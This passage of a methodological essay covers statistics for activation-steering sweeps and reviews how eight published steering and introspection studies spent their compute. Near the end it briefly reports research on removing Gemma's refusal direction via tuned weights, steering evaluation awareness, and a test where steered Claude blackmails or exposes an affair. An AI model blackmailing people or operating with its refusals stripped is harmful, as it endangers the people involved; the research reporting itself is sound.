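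Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) note in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that this excess grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of cells. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 cells and 3.2 for 1,000, so even a small search needs a correction.

In a real sweep, the shared baseline and prompts make the cells' errors correlated. The shared part of the error doesn't affect which cell wins. If any two cells' errors have correlation ρ, the excess is

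excess ≈ 2.3 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

In the design with 400 prompts and one rollout per prompt in every condition, baseline noise gives a correlation of about 0.35 between the cells' estimates, and the excess falls from 7 points to 5.4. Extra baseline rollouts make each estimate more precise but don't reduce the excess further, because they only remove error that the cells share. The excess is smaller if neighbouring cells affect the same prompts or if the cells share random numbers.

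The overestimate is also smaller when one cell really is better than the rest. In the earlier example, one cell had a true rate of 0.35, four had 0.30 and the other 55 had 0.25 or less. With 400 rollouts per cell, the highest measured rate averages about 0.353, only 0.3 percentage points above the best true rate. But the team picks a weaker cell about 18% of the time, so the chosen cell's true rate averages 0.341, and its measured rate is on average 1.2 percentage points too high.

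*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) calls the 0.3 points the global winner's curse and the 1.2 points the selective winner's curse. The 0.9-point difference is the regret, the amount the team loses on average by not always choosing the best cell. A team that reports the effect of the setting it will use needs to correct for the selective winner's curse.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, measured the problem in simulations based on a US trial of job training at 13 sites. The usual estimate for the site that looked best was too high about 85% of the time, and its 95% interval contained the true effect only about 80% of the time.

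But the winner's curse doesn't explain every disappointing replication. In the real trial, the best site raised earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, but in a later attempt to copy its programme at 12 other sites, earnings changed by −$1,135. Correcting for selection barely changed the original estimate, because that site was far ahead of the others. If a steering effect vanishes on new prompts, the team should check whether those prompts differ from the old ones before concluding that the original effect was luck.

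### Measuring the winner again

The simplest remedy is a confirmation set of prompts that the team didn't use in the search. Suppose the team runs the chosen cell and the baseline on 1,000 such prompts, with 2 rollouts per prompt in each condition. This takes 4,000 rollouts and gives a standard error of √((0.04 + 0.30/2)/1,000), or 1.4 points. The ordinary confidence interval is valid however the team searched, because the team didn't use these results to choose the cell.

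If the team has to take the 4,000 rollouts from its original 24,000, the search still gets about 333 per cell instead of 400. Writing the prompts may use more of the budget than running the rollouts, because the prompts serve only one comparison. If writing each prompt counts as 60 rollouts, as before, about 320 prompts with 15 rollouts each give the same precision for less than half the total budget.

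New rollouts on the old prompts would take fewer resources but would remove only part of the excess, because the winning cell may happen to suit those prompts. If all cells have the same true effect, about 1 of the 5.4 excess points remains in the design with 400 prompts. With 40 prompts and 10 rollouts each, about 6 of the nearly 9 excess points remain.

The team should choose a single cell before it looks at the confirmation results. If it confirms four equally good finalists and reports the best, the estimate will again be too high, by about 1.2 points. The team also shouldn't pool the confirmation results with the search results. Pooling would lower the standard error from 1.4 points to 1.2, but it would bring back about a quarter of the search's overestimate.

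A team without a source of new prompts can split the ones it has, searching on one half and measuring the winner on the other. The search gets worse because it uses fewer prompts. In the job-training simulations, using half the data to choose the site lowered the chosen site's true effect by more than 25% on average. Cross-fitting repeats the process with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates. This recovers some precision, but the winning cell may differ between the halves, in which case the average doesn't estimate the effect of either cell.

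### Correcting the winner's estimate without new data

When nobody can run more rollouts, such as when a reader is interpreting a published sweep, one approach is conditional inference. It considers only repetitions of the experiment in which the same cell wins. In these, the winner's estimate must exceed the runner-up's, so its distribution is a bell curve with the lower part cut off.

When the winner is barely ahead, its estimate lies just above the cut-off. Even a cell with a very low true effect would land there if it won, so the interval has to include very low effects. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a proof that the expected length of such intervals is infinite.

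Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey recommend a hybrid method, which keeps the conditional interval within an interval valid for all candidates at once. They applied the methods to estimates of how much children's later incomes depend on the neighbourhood where they grow up. For the best-looking neighbourhoods in 50 areas, the average interval was 1.13 percentile points wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid method and 21.46 with the purely conditional method.

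Shrinkage corrects the estimates themselves by pulling each one towards the average of all cells:

shrunken estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average of all cells

w = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + squared standard error)

The team estimates the variance of the true effects by subtracting the squared standard error from the variance of the 60 estimates. The standard error should exclude the baseline noise that all cells share. If the cells all have the same effect, w is close to zero and the winner's estimate moves almost all the way back to the average, as it should.

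The method is less accurate when a few cells stand out. In the example where the best rate is 0.35, the true effects average 2.2 points and w is about 0.69. The estimate for a winner measured at 15.3 points shrinks to 11.2, although the true effect of the chosen cell averages 14.1. The correction is too strong because most cells have no effect, and the formula treats a large effect as less likely than it is.

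Intervals based on shrinkage can fail for the same reason. In the neighbourhood simulations, they contained the true value between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the area, and less often where the distribution of true effects was further from a bell curve.

Berman and colleagues compared many of these corrections in simulations and found that none was best for every purpose. The uncorrected estimate did best when the differences between treatments were large, and cross-fitting did best when they were small. Bootstrap corrections often had the lowest squared error when the differences were moderate, but they depended on settings that are hard to choose. Removing bias also tends to add variance, so a corrected estimate may no longer show that the winner beats the baseline. For a steering team that can still run its model, a confirmation set seems clearly better than any of these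 corrections.

### Intervals for a whole map

*Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) points out that estimates near the top of a ranked table are biased upwards and those near the bottom are biased downwards. The same biases affect the highest and lowest estimates in a map of 60 cells.

Simultaneous intervals let readers look at any cell they like. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of cells. With 60 cells, each interval has an error rate of 0.05/60 and extends 3.34 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96. The probability that all 60 intervals contain their true effects is at least 95%, whatever the correlations between cells. With 400 prompts, one steered rollout and six baseline rollouts per prompt, this correction widens the intervals from ±4.8 points to ±8.2. Returning to ±4.8 points would take almost three times as many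 prompts.

The team can narrow the intervals somewhat by accounting for correlations between the cells' errors. It bootstraps its 400 prompts, keeping each prompt's outcomes in all cells together, then recalculates the effects and records the largest change in any cell, in standard errors. After repeating this a few thousand times, it replaces 3.34 with the 95th percentile of these largest changes. The intervals become much narrower only if the errors are highly correlated.

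Zrnic and Fithian developed an interval for the winner that ignores candidates with no realistic chance of winning. If the winner is far enough ahead, the interval becomes the ordinary one. In the version based on Bonferroni, however, the lower end differs from its Bonferroni value only when some cell trails the winner by more than four Bonferroni half-widths. This sweep is unlikely to contain a gap that large, which would be 33 points, so the lower end would stay at its Bonferroni value.

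If the team wants a list of cells that probably work, Bonferroni may be too strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives on the list. The team sorts the 60 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/60, and lists the first k cells. If the list has 20 cells, about one may be a false positive.

### Averages from an adaptive search

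Bias can come from allocation as well as selection. If early results decide which cells get more rollouts, a cell's average is biased, usually downward, even if the team picked that cell in advance.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) give a small example in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. A team runs one rollout in each of two cells, then a third in the cell that did better, with ties going to cell 1. Suppose both true rates are 0.35. Cell 2 gets the third rollout only if it produced a "yes" and cell 1 a "no", which happens with probability 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. Its average then falls from 1 to an expected 0.675. If cell 2's first rollout was a "no", its average stays at 0 because the team never runs it again. Since only a first "yes" can be averaged with another rollout, cell 2's expected average is 0.276 instead of 0.35.

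Shin and colleagues derive a general formula:

bias of a cell's average = −covariance(average, number of rollouts) / expected number of rollouts

The covariance is positive whenever a cell gets more rollouts because its average is high. This can happen even if the team allocates rollouts according to variance and isn't looking for the best cell. Below a rate of 0.5, a cell with more "yes" outcomes appears noisier, so it gets more rollouts.

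They also prove that stopping when a cell looks good biases its average upwards instead, as does choosing the cell with the highest average. The winner of an adaptive search is subject to all of these biases, and their total can be positive or negative, so a team can't assume that they cancel.

If a search assigns rollouts at random with known probabilities, we can correct its estimates for bias, as *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) does for rollouts divided by Neyman allocation. At each step, the method records each cell's average outcome so far. If the step samples a cell, the method subtracts that cell's average from the new outcome, divides the result by the probability of sampling the cell, and adds it to the recorded value. The division gives more weight to outcomes that were unlikely to be sampled, which makes the mean of a cell's recorded values unbiased. Sequential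 halving can't use this method, because a dropped cell has no chance of further rollouts.

### Looking at the results more than once

Teams often check results as they arrive and stop when a 95% confidence interval excludes zero. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one sample size fixed in advance. If the intervention has no effect and the team checks five times at equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is 14%. With ten checks it is 19%, and it keeps growing with more checks.

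A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true effect, however often the team looks and whatever makes it stop. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, give a formula for large samples. After t prompts, the interval extends to either side of the estimate by

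s × √[ 2(λt + 1)/(λt²) × ln(20√(λt + 1)) ]

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt effects, and 20 is 1 divided by the permitted error rate of 0.05. The team sets λ before it starts, to choose the sample size at which the interval is tightest relative to an ordinary one. With λ = 0.02, that size is around 400 prompts, where the interval extends 3.0 standard errors to either side. In the design above, this gives ±7.4 points, compared with ±4.8 for an ordinary interval.

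The interval is therefore about 55% wider at 400 prompts and 66% wider at 100. Matching the ordinary width would take about 2.4 times as many prompts, although a team can still save compute if large effects let it stop early. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, construct sequences that don't rely on large samples and report that these can stay less than twice as wide as ordinary intervals.

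Intervals that stay valid however long sampling continues are wider than a team with a fixed budget needs. Mathis and Waudby-Smith get narrower intervals by guaranteeing them only between a first look and a final sample size. In one simulated run with six conditions, their method separated the best two after about 800 observations, while intervals without a final sample size still hadn't done so after 1,500.

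If the team can plan a few looks at the data in advance, older methods from clinical trials work well. For five equally spaced looks, Pocock's rule (1977) raises the z threshold from 1.96 to 2.41 at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's rule (1979) requires very strong evidence at early looks but only 2.04 at the last, so it loses almost no power if the experiment runs to the end. Mathis and Waudby-Smith found that a few planned looks give a better chance of detecting an effect, while continuous monitoring allows experiments to stop sooner on average.

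These methods correct for choosing among 60 cells only if the team also divides the permitted error by 60. The 20 in the formula above then becomes 1,200, and the intervals extend at least about 4.3 standard errors from the estimate. These intervals are very wide, but they let the team stop at any time and report any cell.

### Small samples and zero counts

If a steered model makes no false claims in 30 control runs, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as it did for pilot cells with no "yes" answers.

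The correct limit comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making this result too surprising. With a true rate p, the chance of no false positives in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n runs produce no false positives, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is about 3/n. The exact bound is 9.5% for 30 runs and 5.8% for 50. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a false positive.

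The limit assumes independent runs. Suppose the 30 runs are 10 prompts with 3 rollouts each, and each prompt either always or never triggers the behaviour. The team then has only 10 independent observations, and the limit rises to 26%.

It also assumes that the team didn't pick the cell because it showed no false positives. A cell with a true false-positive rate of 5% has a 21% chance of showing none in 30 runs. If all 60 cells had that rate, about 13 of them would show none.

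The ordinary interval is also unreliable for small counts above zero. With one "yes" in 30 runs, it extends from −3% to 10%. The Wilson interval, which contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p, extends from 0.6% to 17%. It is a sensible default for a single rate, and Qiu cites work showing that ordinary intervals can be unreliable even for evaluations with a few hundred items.

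### Too few independent groups

A standard error based on the spread of the per-prompt differences already accounts for repeated rollouts. If several prompts come from one template, the team should use the spread of the per-template differences instead.

Resampling whole groups works only if there are enough of them. Qiu tested intervals made by resampling whole templates on 100 school maths problems. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. For 40 programming tasks, resampling whole repositories gave 82% coverage with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because a single repository contains no information about how much repositories differ.

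Pilot data can be used to estimate how much problems depend on one another when the main data can't. Qiu took the ordinary interval, which treats problems as independent, and multiplied its width by the square root of a design effect estimated from other questions or from earlier systems' results. Coverage rose to between 93% and 98%, even for tasks from a single repository. The correction failed for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, which isn't a simple average. Coverage for that measure was only 76% with 10 templates.

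A steering team with ten templates could widen its intervals in the same way, using a correlation estimated from a pilot with more templates. Without a pilot, it should at least replace 1.96 with 2.26, the t-distribution value for ten groups, and report that the interval is based on ten templates.

### What to report

The most useful thing a team can publish is a file with one row per rollout, giving the prompt, its template, the cell, the random seed, the judge and the verdict, including whether the text was coherent. This is a small file even for 24,000 rollouts, and readers can recompute any error from it. The report also needs to state what the file can't show:

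- every layer, strength, vector and judge instruction the team tried, including those it dropped early or tried informally
- where the prompts came from and which population they represent
- the rule that divided the rollouts, with the sampling probabilities if it was random
- how often the team looked at the results, and why it stopped when it did
- whether the chosen cell's effect comes from the search or from fresh prompts, and when the team fixed its choice
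- what each interval covers, and which groups its standard error treats as independent

The last item matters because an interval for a fixed set of tasks, like the intervals Cheng and colleagues construct, can be very narrow without covering new tasks.

The main result of the invented sweep might read: "We searched 12 layers and 5 strengths on 400 prompts, with one rollout per prompt in each cell and six per prompt in the baseline. Layer 20 at strength 4 had the largest effect, 17 points. We then ran only that cell and the baseline on 1,000 fresh prompts from the same source, with two rollouts per prompt. The effect was 14 points (95% interval 11 to 17). The standard error, calculated from per-prompt differences, was 1.4 points."

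## How published studies have spent their budgets

Published sweeps divide their compute in very different ways. The table below covers eight studies from 2025 and 2026, chosen because each changes a language model's internals and describes its design in enough detail to show how it divided its runs. They aren't a representative sample, because three of them are about introspection and teams that document their budgets are probably more careful than average.

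*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two small Gemma models and found that prompting worked best. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and steered with some of them. In the table, the row for *Emotion Concepts* covers a test of the model's preferences, and the row for Lederman and Mahowald covers only Qwen.

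| Study | Layers × strengths | Prompts or concepts × rollouts in each cell | Runs without intervention | Scoring | How the setting was chosen | Data behind the main result | Average, spread or interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | 15 × 5 | 821 words × 1 | 30 | Claude 3 Haiku | Main results cover every layer | The sweep itself | 95% Wilson intervals |
| Lindsey | Evenly spaced layers (number not stated) × 4 | 50 trials, words drawn from a list of 50 | 100 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Best rate for each model | The sweep, then variants at the same setting | Standard errors |
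| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Sweep of layers, then one layer and strength | 500 words × 100 | Rate of 0%, count not given with it | GPT-4.1-mini | Highest introspection rate | The same 500 words | 95% intervals, some across words |
| *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* | 113 of 310 model-layer combinations judged × up to 10 | 1,000 prompts × 1 | The same 1,000 prompts | GPT-5.4, scores 0–3 | Largest change among judged layers | The same prompts | No interval in the main steering results |
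| Wu and colleagues | 2 preset layers per model × several strengths | 500 concepts × 10 instructions × 1 | Prompting and fine-tuning as rival methods | A language model, three scores of 0–2 | Best strength on five instructions | The other five instructions | Averages over concepts |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Middle layers together × 1 | 4,032 pairs of 64 activities | All 4,032 pairs | Token scores, no judge | Earlier analysis of layers | The same 64 activities | Correlation over 35 vectors |
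| Hundia and colleagues | 22 × 5 | 50 questions × 1 | The same questions | Share correct | Best on validation questions | 50 separate test questions | Medians over behaviours and models |
| Méloux and colleagues | Every connection, no strengths | Three tasks | Unpatched runs | Model outputs, no judge | Largest estimated effects | 100 resampled datasets | Overlap between circuits |

### One trial per concept, or a hundred

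The three introspection studies test whether a model notices an injected word. The words are the random factor, like the prompts in the invented sweep. Lederman and Mahowald ran one trial per word in each of 75 cells, for a total of 61,575 trials on Qwen. Lindsey ran 50 trials in each cell. Macar and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, ran 100 trials for each of 500 words in a single cell, for a total of 50,000.

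Those 50,000 trials gave an average detection rate of 38.2%. If they were independent, the standard error would be √(0.382 × 0.618/50,000), or 0.2 percentage points. But the model never detected 63 of the words and detected 55 others at least 90% of the time, so the average depends far more on the choice of words than on the outcome of any one trial.

The published figures are enough for a rough recalculation of the standard error. The 242 words with rates of 32% or more averaged about 66%, and the other 258 averaged about 9%. That gap alone gives the rates a standard deviation of 29 points, so the standard error is at least 29/√500 = 1.3 points. Differences within the two groups raise it to about 1.5, roughly seven times the naive figure. Macar and colleagues report "38.2 ± 1.5" for this model and setting in a comparison of training methods, so they seem to have calculated the error over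 words, which is the right way to support a claim about words in general.

With these figures, the variance between words is about 0.105 and the variance within words about 0.131. If the same variances applied to the other studies, which used different models, the designs would compare like this:

| Words × trials per word | Trials in the cell | Standard error of the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 6.9 points |
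| 821 × 1 | 821 | 1.7 points |
| 500 × 10 | 5,000 | 1.5 points |
| 500 × 100 | 50,000 | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 × 10 | 50,000 | 0.5 points |

For estimating the average rate, 821 single trials work nearly as well as 50,000 trials on 500 words. But Macar and colleagues also needed a rate for each word, because they sorted the words into detected and undetected groups and tried to predict each word's rate from its vector. With 100 trials, the rate for a word near the 32% cut-off has a standard error of 4.7 points. With one trial per word, they couldn't have sorted the words.

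Lederman and Mahowald used their large set of injected words to study Qwen's wrong guesses. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong word, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. To test whether its other wrong guesses were also unusually concrete, they excluded "apple", which left 918 usable guesses. These were more concrete than the injected words by 0.30 standard deviations. With only 50 injected words, the same sweep would have left about 56 such guesses, too few to measure a difference of that size well.

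Lindsey ran only 50 trials per cell, but the main aim was to find out whether models can ever notice an injection, which takes much less data than measuring how often they do. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at its best setting and raised no false alarms in 100 controls. If injection made no difference, ten successes would all fall among the 50 injected trials only about once in 100,000 experiments, so the evidence is convincing even after allowing for a search over many cells. The success rate is much less certain, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 33%.

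Lindsey drew the word for each trial at random from a list of 50. If words could repeat, 50 draws would cover only 32 of the words on average. Using each word once would have improved the design slightly by covering all 50 in the same number of trials.

### Thirty controls for 61,575 injections

Lederman and Mahowald ran only 30 unsteered trials on Qwen and 50 on Llama. None of them produced a claim of detection, but 30 trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 9.5%.

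The small number of controls hardly matters at layer 30, where 53.9% of Qwen's coherent replies reported an injection. At layer 80, only 3.6% did. Lederman and Mahowald note that the detection rate was above zero at every layer, but it should be compared with the false-alarm rate. If Qwen's false-alarm rate without steering were also 3.6%, 30 controls would still produce no false alarms in a third of experiments. For Llama's weakest layer, with a detection rate of 4.3% and 50 controls, the same calculation gives 11%. Naming the correct word is better evidence at these layers, because a false alarm would rarely include it.

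Running 821 controls, as many as in one steered cell, would have added only 1.3% to the sweep, and zero false alarms among them would have lowered the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 0.4%. The earlier rule for sizing a shared baseline gives about 1,500 runs if the true false-alarm rate is 1% and a typical cell's detection rate is 30%.

This number by itself is not a fair measure of their controls. Their 20 unrelated questions alone took 15,000 steered trials per model. They chose the ten words that the model had detected most often, which makes the test harder to pass. They also used all 821 words to ask about injections into another model, and tested four false claims about experience, such as seeing the user's face.

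Some of these controls changed the conclusions. At many layers, steered models reported injections in another model about as often as in themselves, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers where that happened less. Extra unsteered runs could not have revealed this problem, so it was reasonable for them to put most of the control budget into new questions. But they could also have added a few hundred unsteered runs.

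The 15,000 trials use only ten words, which makes them less informative than they look. Each question has 750 steered trials, 75 for each word, so Qwen's frequent claims of a special interest in fruits could come from most of the words or from only two or three.

Lindsey ran 100 control trials, twice as many as in a steered cell, which puts the upper limit on false alarms at 3%. That rate applies only to the wording that produced it. When Lindsey instead asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without injection and in 42% of 50 trials with it. Only two of those 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected word, so the yes-or-no score alone would have been misleading. Every new wording needs its own controls, and someone should read the replies.

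The imbalance is more serious in one of Macar and colleagues' follow-up experiments. They removed the direction associated with refusals from five models and measured the change in detection rate minus false-alarm rate. Each setting had 500 injection trials but only 10 controls, so a single control could move the false-alarm rate by 10 points. They reported each model's largest gain over several layers and strengths. For Gemma 3 27B it was 58.2 points, far too large to be due to the controls. For OLMo 3.1 32B it was 14.6 points, much of which could be due to one or two controls, and the average gain at strength 2 was negligible.

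To solve this, Macar and colleagues would have had to write more versions of the control prompt. More repeats wouldn't have helped, because the team scored these trials from the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", which involves no sampling, and the trials covered only ten trial numbers.

### How the studies chose their settings

Most of these studies used the same data to pick a promising setting and to report its result. How much this matters depends on how many settings they tried and how precisely they measured each one.

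Choosing the best layer and strength could have inflated Lindsey's success rate by a fair amount. At a rate of 20%, 50 trials have a standard error of 5.7 points. Strengths 2 and 4 performed about equally well, and if their true rates were identical, the better of the two would look about 3 points too good on average. Searching over several layers could add to this bias. Lindsey kept the same layer and strength in some later tests, which serve as an informal confirmation. A reworded prompt succeeded in 18% of 50 trials, close to the original rate, and new lists of words, including countries and famous people, gave successes in every category.

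The comparison between Claude models is weaker. Lindsey used each model's best layer and strength, again with 50 trials per setting. The difference between a model at 20% and one at 10% has a standard error of 7 points, without accounting for the search over layers and strengths. The study therefore provides little evidence about the order of the models below the top two.

Macar and colleagues chose layer 37 and strength 4 because they gave the highest introspection rate on 500 words. With that many words, chance probably inflated the rate only a little. They focused on Gemma 3 27B mainly because tools for analysing its internal features were openly available, but it also did best on this task among open models of similar size. The 38.2% is therefore the rate for a good model at a good setting, not one to expect from another model.

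They were more careful when they trained an extra vector to help the model report injections. They trained it on 400 words and tested it on 100 others. At layer 29, detection on the new words rose by 74.7 points. However, they seem to have picked layer 29 because it gave the largest gains on those same 100 words, so the test wasn't independent of the choice of layer. This hardly affects the result, because the standard error is at most about 4 points. Picking the best layer could explain a gain of 5 points, but not one of 75.

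Lederman and Mahowald reported every layer, which avoids most of the winner's curse, but they selected strengths for Llama. They tested nine and kept the four that reached a detection rate of at least 25% at the best layer and stayed coherent often enough. They ran 59,112 Llama trials, but the total of 26,272 counts only those at the four selected strengths. Dropping the weak strengths raises the average for each layer, so the main Llama figures describe strengths at which the method works. They show the weaker strengths in an appendix.

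Wu and colleagues confirmed their choices of strength with little extra compute. For each concept, they generated responses to ten instructions at several strengths, chose the best strength on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. Five responses are too few to find the best strength reliably, so they must often have chosen one that was slightly worse. That lowers the average score a little but doesn't inflate it. With 500 concepts, each method's average at one layer is based on 2,500 scored responses.

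The way they combined scores also made the choice safer. A judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and they took the harmonic mean:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a strength that produces only garbled text can't be selected as the best, however strongly the text expresses the concept.

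A weakness of their design is that they fixed the layers in advance, at 10 and 20 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 20 and 31 in the 9-billion one. Steering methods might have come closer to prompting if the layer had been tuned separately for each method. Scores for single concepts are also very imprecise with five test instructions, so the benchmark is much better for comparing methods than for identifying easily steered concepts.

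### Responses that nobody scored

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes the largest sweep of the eight. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau built a vector from prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator. They tested whether steering with it produces responses stating that the model is being evaluated. They ran 3,374 steering experiments with 1,000 prompts each, or about 3.4 million responses of up to 2,048 tokens each.

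The judge scored responses from only 113 of the 310 combinations of model and layer:

| Models | Layers judged |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 |
| Olmo3-7B, four training stages | 8 each |
| Olmo3-32B, four training stages | 10 each |

Generating long responses usually uses more compute than anything else in a sweep, so it makes little sense to generate them and then leave most of them unscored. Using fewer prompts would have been better. With 200 prompts per cell, the study could have generated and judged responses at every layer, about 675,000 in total. That is a fifth of the number it generated, and well below the 1.1 million verdicts that 113 layers would need if the judge scored all ten strengths.

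Judging 200 prompts per cell instead of a thousand would have lost them little precision. The largest effects in the four main models ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Even if every non-zero score were a 3, which gives the largest possible variance, an average of 0.2 over 200 prompts would have a standard error of only 0.05. They didn't need the extra precision, and they could have missed a larger effect at a layer they didn't judge.

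The gaps also affect their comparison of model sizes. They found that steering had a weaker effect on Olmo3-32B than on Olmo3-7B at every training stage, but they judged layers 0 to 28 of the smaller model and only layers 22 to 40 of the larger one. If the larger model responds most at layer 15 or 50, the comparison would miss that response.

Other decisions in this sweep were sensible. The researchers generated one response per prompt, which is enough at temperature zero, and used the same 1,000 prompts with and without steering. They say they lacked the compute to steer all six of their models, so they did not steer Gemma and Nemotron and kept two families that let them compare sizes and training stages.

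The main results don't include a random vector as a control, although the strongest steering added a vector as long as a typical activation. Steering in both directions partly controls for the disturbance this causes, because strengths of −1 and +1 add vectors of equal length. In three of the models, the negative direction raised the score much more than the positive one, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The results for Qwen3-32B were irregular, so a random vector would have been more useful there.

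### Savings that hold up

The most efficient design in the table comes from Sofroniew and colleagues. They asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer and compared its scores for the tokens "A" and "B", so they needed neither long responses nor a judge. They used all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities, so each pair appears in both orders, which balances any preference for the first option. Testing 35 emotion vectors on all of these pairs takes about 141,000 forward passes, far less compute than generating the same number of written answers.

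Each run applied steering to the tokens of 32 activities and left the other 32 alone. Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, summarised the model's choices. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Elo scores are relative, so the unsteered half isn't an untouched baseline. When the model chooses steered activities more often, the others must lose those comparisons.

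Across the 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the same emotion had predicted preferences before steering. If we treat the vectors as independent, the 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.92. Sofroniew and colleagues chose some emotions with positive links to preference and some with negative links. This helps test whether a relationship exists, just as widely spaced doses help estimate a slope, but it also tends to make the correlation higher than it would be for 35 emotions drawn at random from the 171.

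Macar and colleagues saved compute by matching the size of each experiment to its purpose. After measuring every word 100 times, they switched off groups of internal features that push the model towards answering "no injection". These tests used 100 randomly chosen words with 10 trials each, 2% of the number of trials in the main measurement. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Given the variances above, the starting rate has a standard error of about 3.4 points, which is small enough to detect a drop of 29 points.

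They also ran a large search to weaken refusals in Gemma, using TPE to tune 14 weights over 500 trials of 30 harmful requests each. A judge scored the responses for harmfulness and coherence. The search never used the detection rate, their main result, so it couldn't select settings where detection looked high by luck. Detection then rose from 10.8% to 63.8% at strength 2. Teams can often do the same when they have one measure for tuning and another for their main question.

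Sharing data between concepts also saves compute. Wu and colleagues used one set of unsteered example responses for all their concepts, which they said was to reduce generation, and only 144 training examples per concept. They wanted to test steering as a practical alternative to methods that need much more data. The shared responses give the concepts some errors in common, as the shared baseline does in the invented sweep, but generating a separate set for each of 500 concepts would have been a poor use of the budget.

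### Errors that recur

Several studies had enough data but treated related observations as independent. Lederman and Mahowald's 918 wrong guesses come from a sweep in which each word appears in 75 cells, so one word can contribute many guesses. They calculated the p-value for the guesses' concreteness as if the guesses were independent. They also used chi-squared tests to compare steering during the whole response with steering during the prompt alone. These tests assume independent trials, but both conditions used the same 821 words at the same strengths. Calculating a difference for each word before testing would solve both problems.

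The Wilson intervals may be too narrow, depending on how they set the random seed, which they fixed so that others could reproduce the results. If the software restarted from that seed for every trial, all 821 words in a cell would share the same random numbers, and a draw that favours "yes" would raise the whole cell's rate. Setting the seed only once at the start would avoid this problem. They later ran four more repetitions at four layers and two strengths, which could be used to check whether the intervals are too narrow, provided the repetitions used different seeds.

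Relying on one situation is harder to fix by analysis. Lederman and Mahowald covered 821 words but used a single wording for their main result. Jung and colleagues generated all their stories from one instruction. Lindsey acknowledges using only one or a few prompt templates per experiment and warns that the results could depend significantly on them. All of these intervals can be correct without showing what would happen with another prompt.

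Studies often have a good reason to use few scenarios. Testing whether a model will blackmail someone takes a detailed story with a motive, an opportunity and a victim, and a hundred such stories are much harder to write than a hundred questions. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude in such a test. According to the technology news site The Decoder, a stronger "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate and a stronger "calm" vector lowered it. When a team can't write more scenarios, it makes sense to repeat the ones it has, but the confidence interval then applies only to those scenarios.

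The same test shows why a single strength and a single score can mislead. A moderate amount of the "angry" vector raised the blackmail rate, but at high strengths Claude told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as leverage. A sweep that recorded only the blackmail rate would show it falling at high strengths, and a team that didn't read the responses might mistake that for an improvement.
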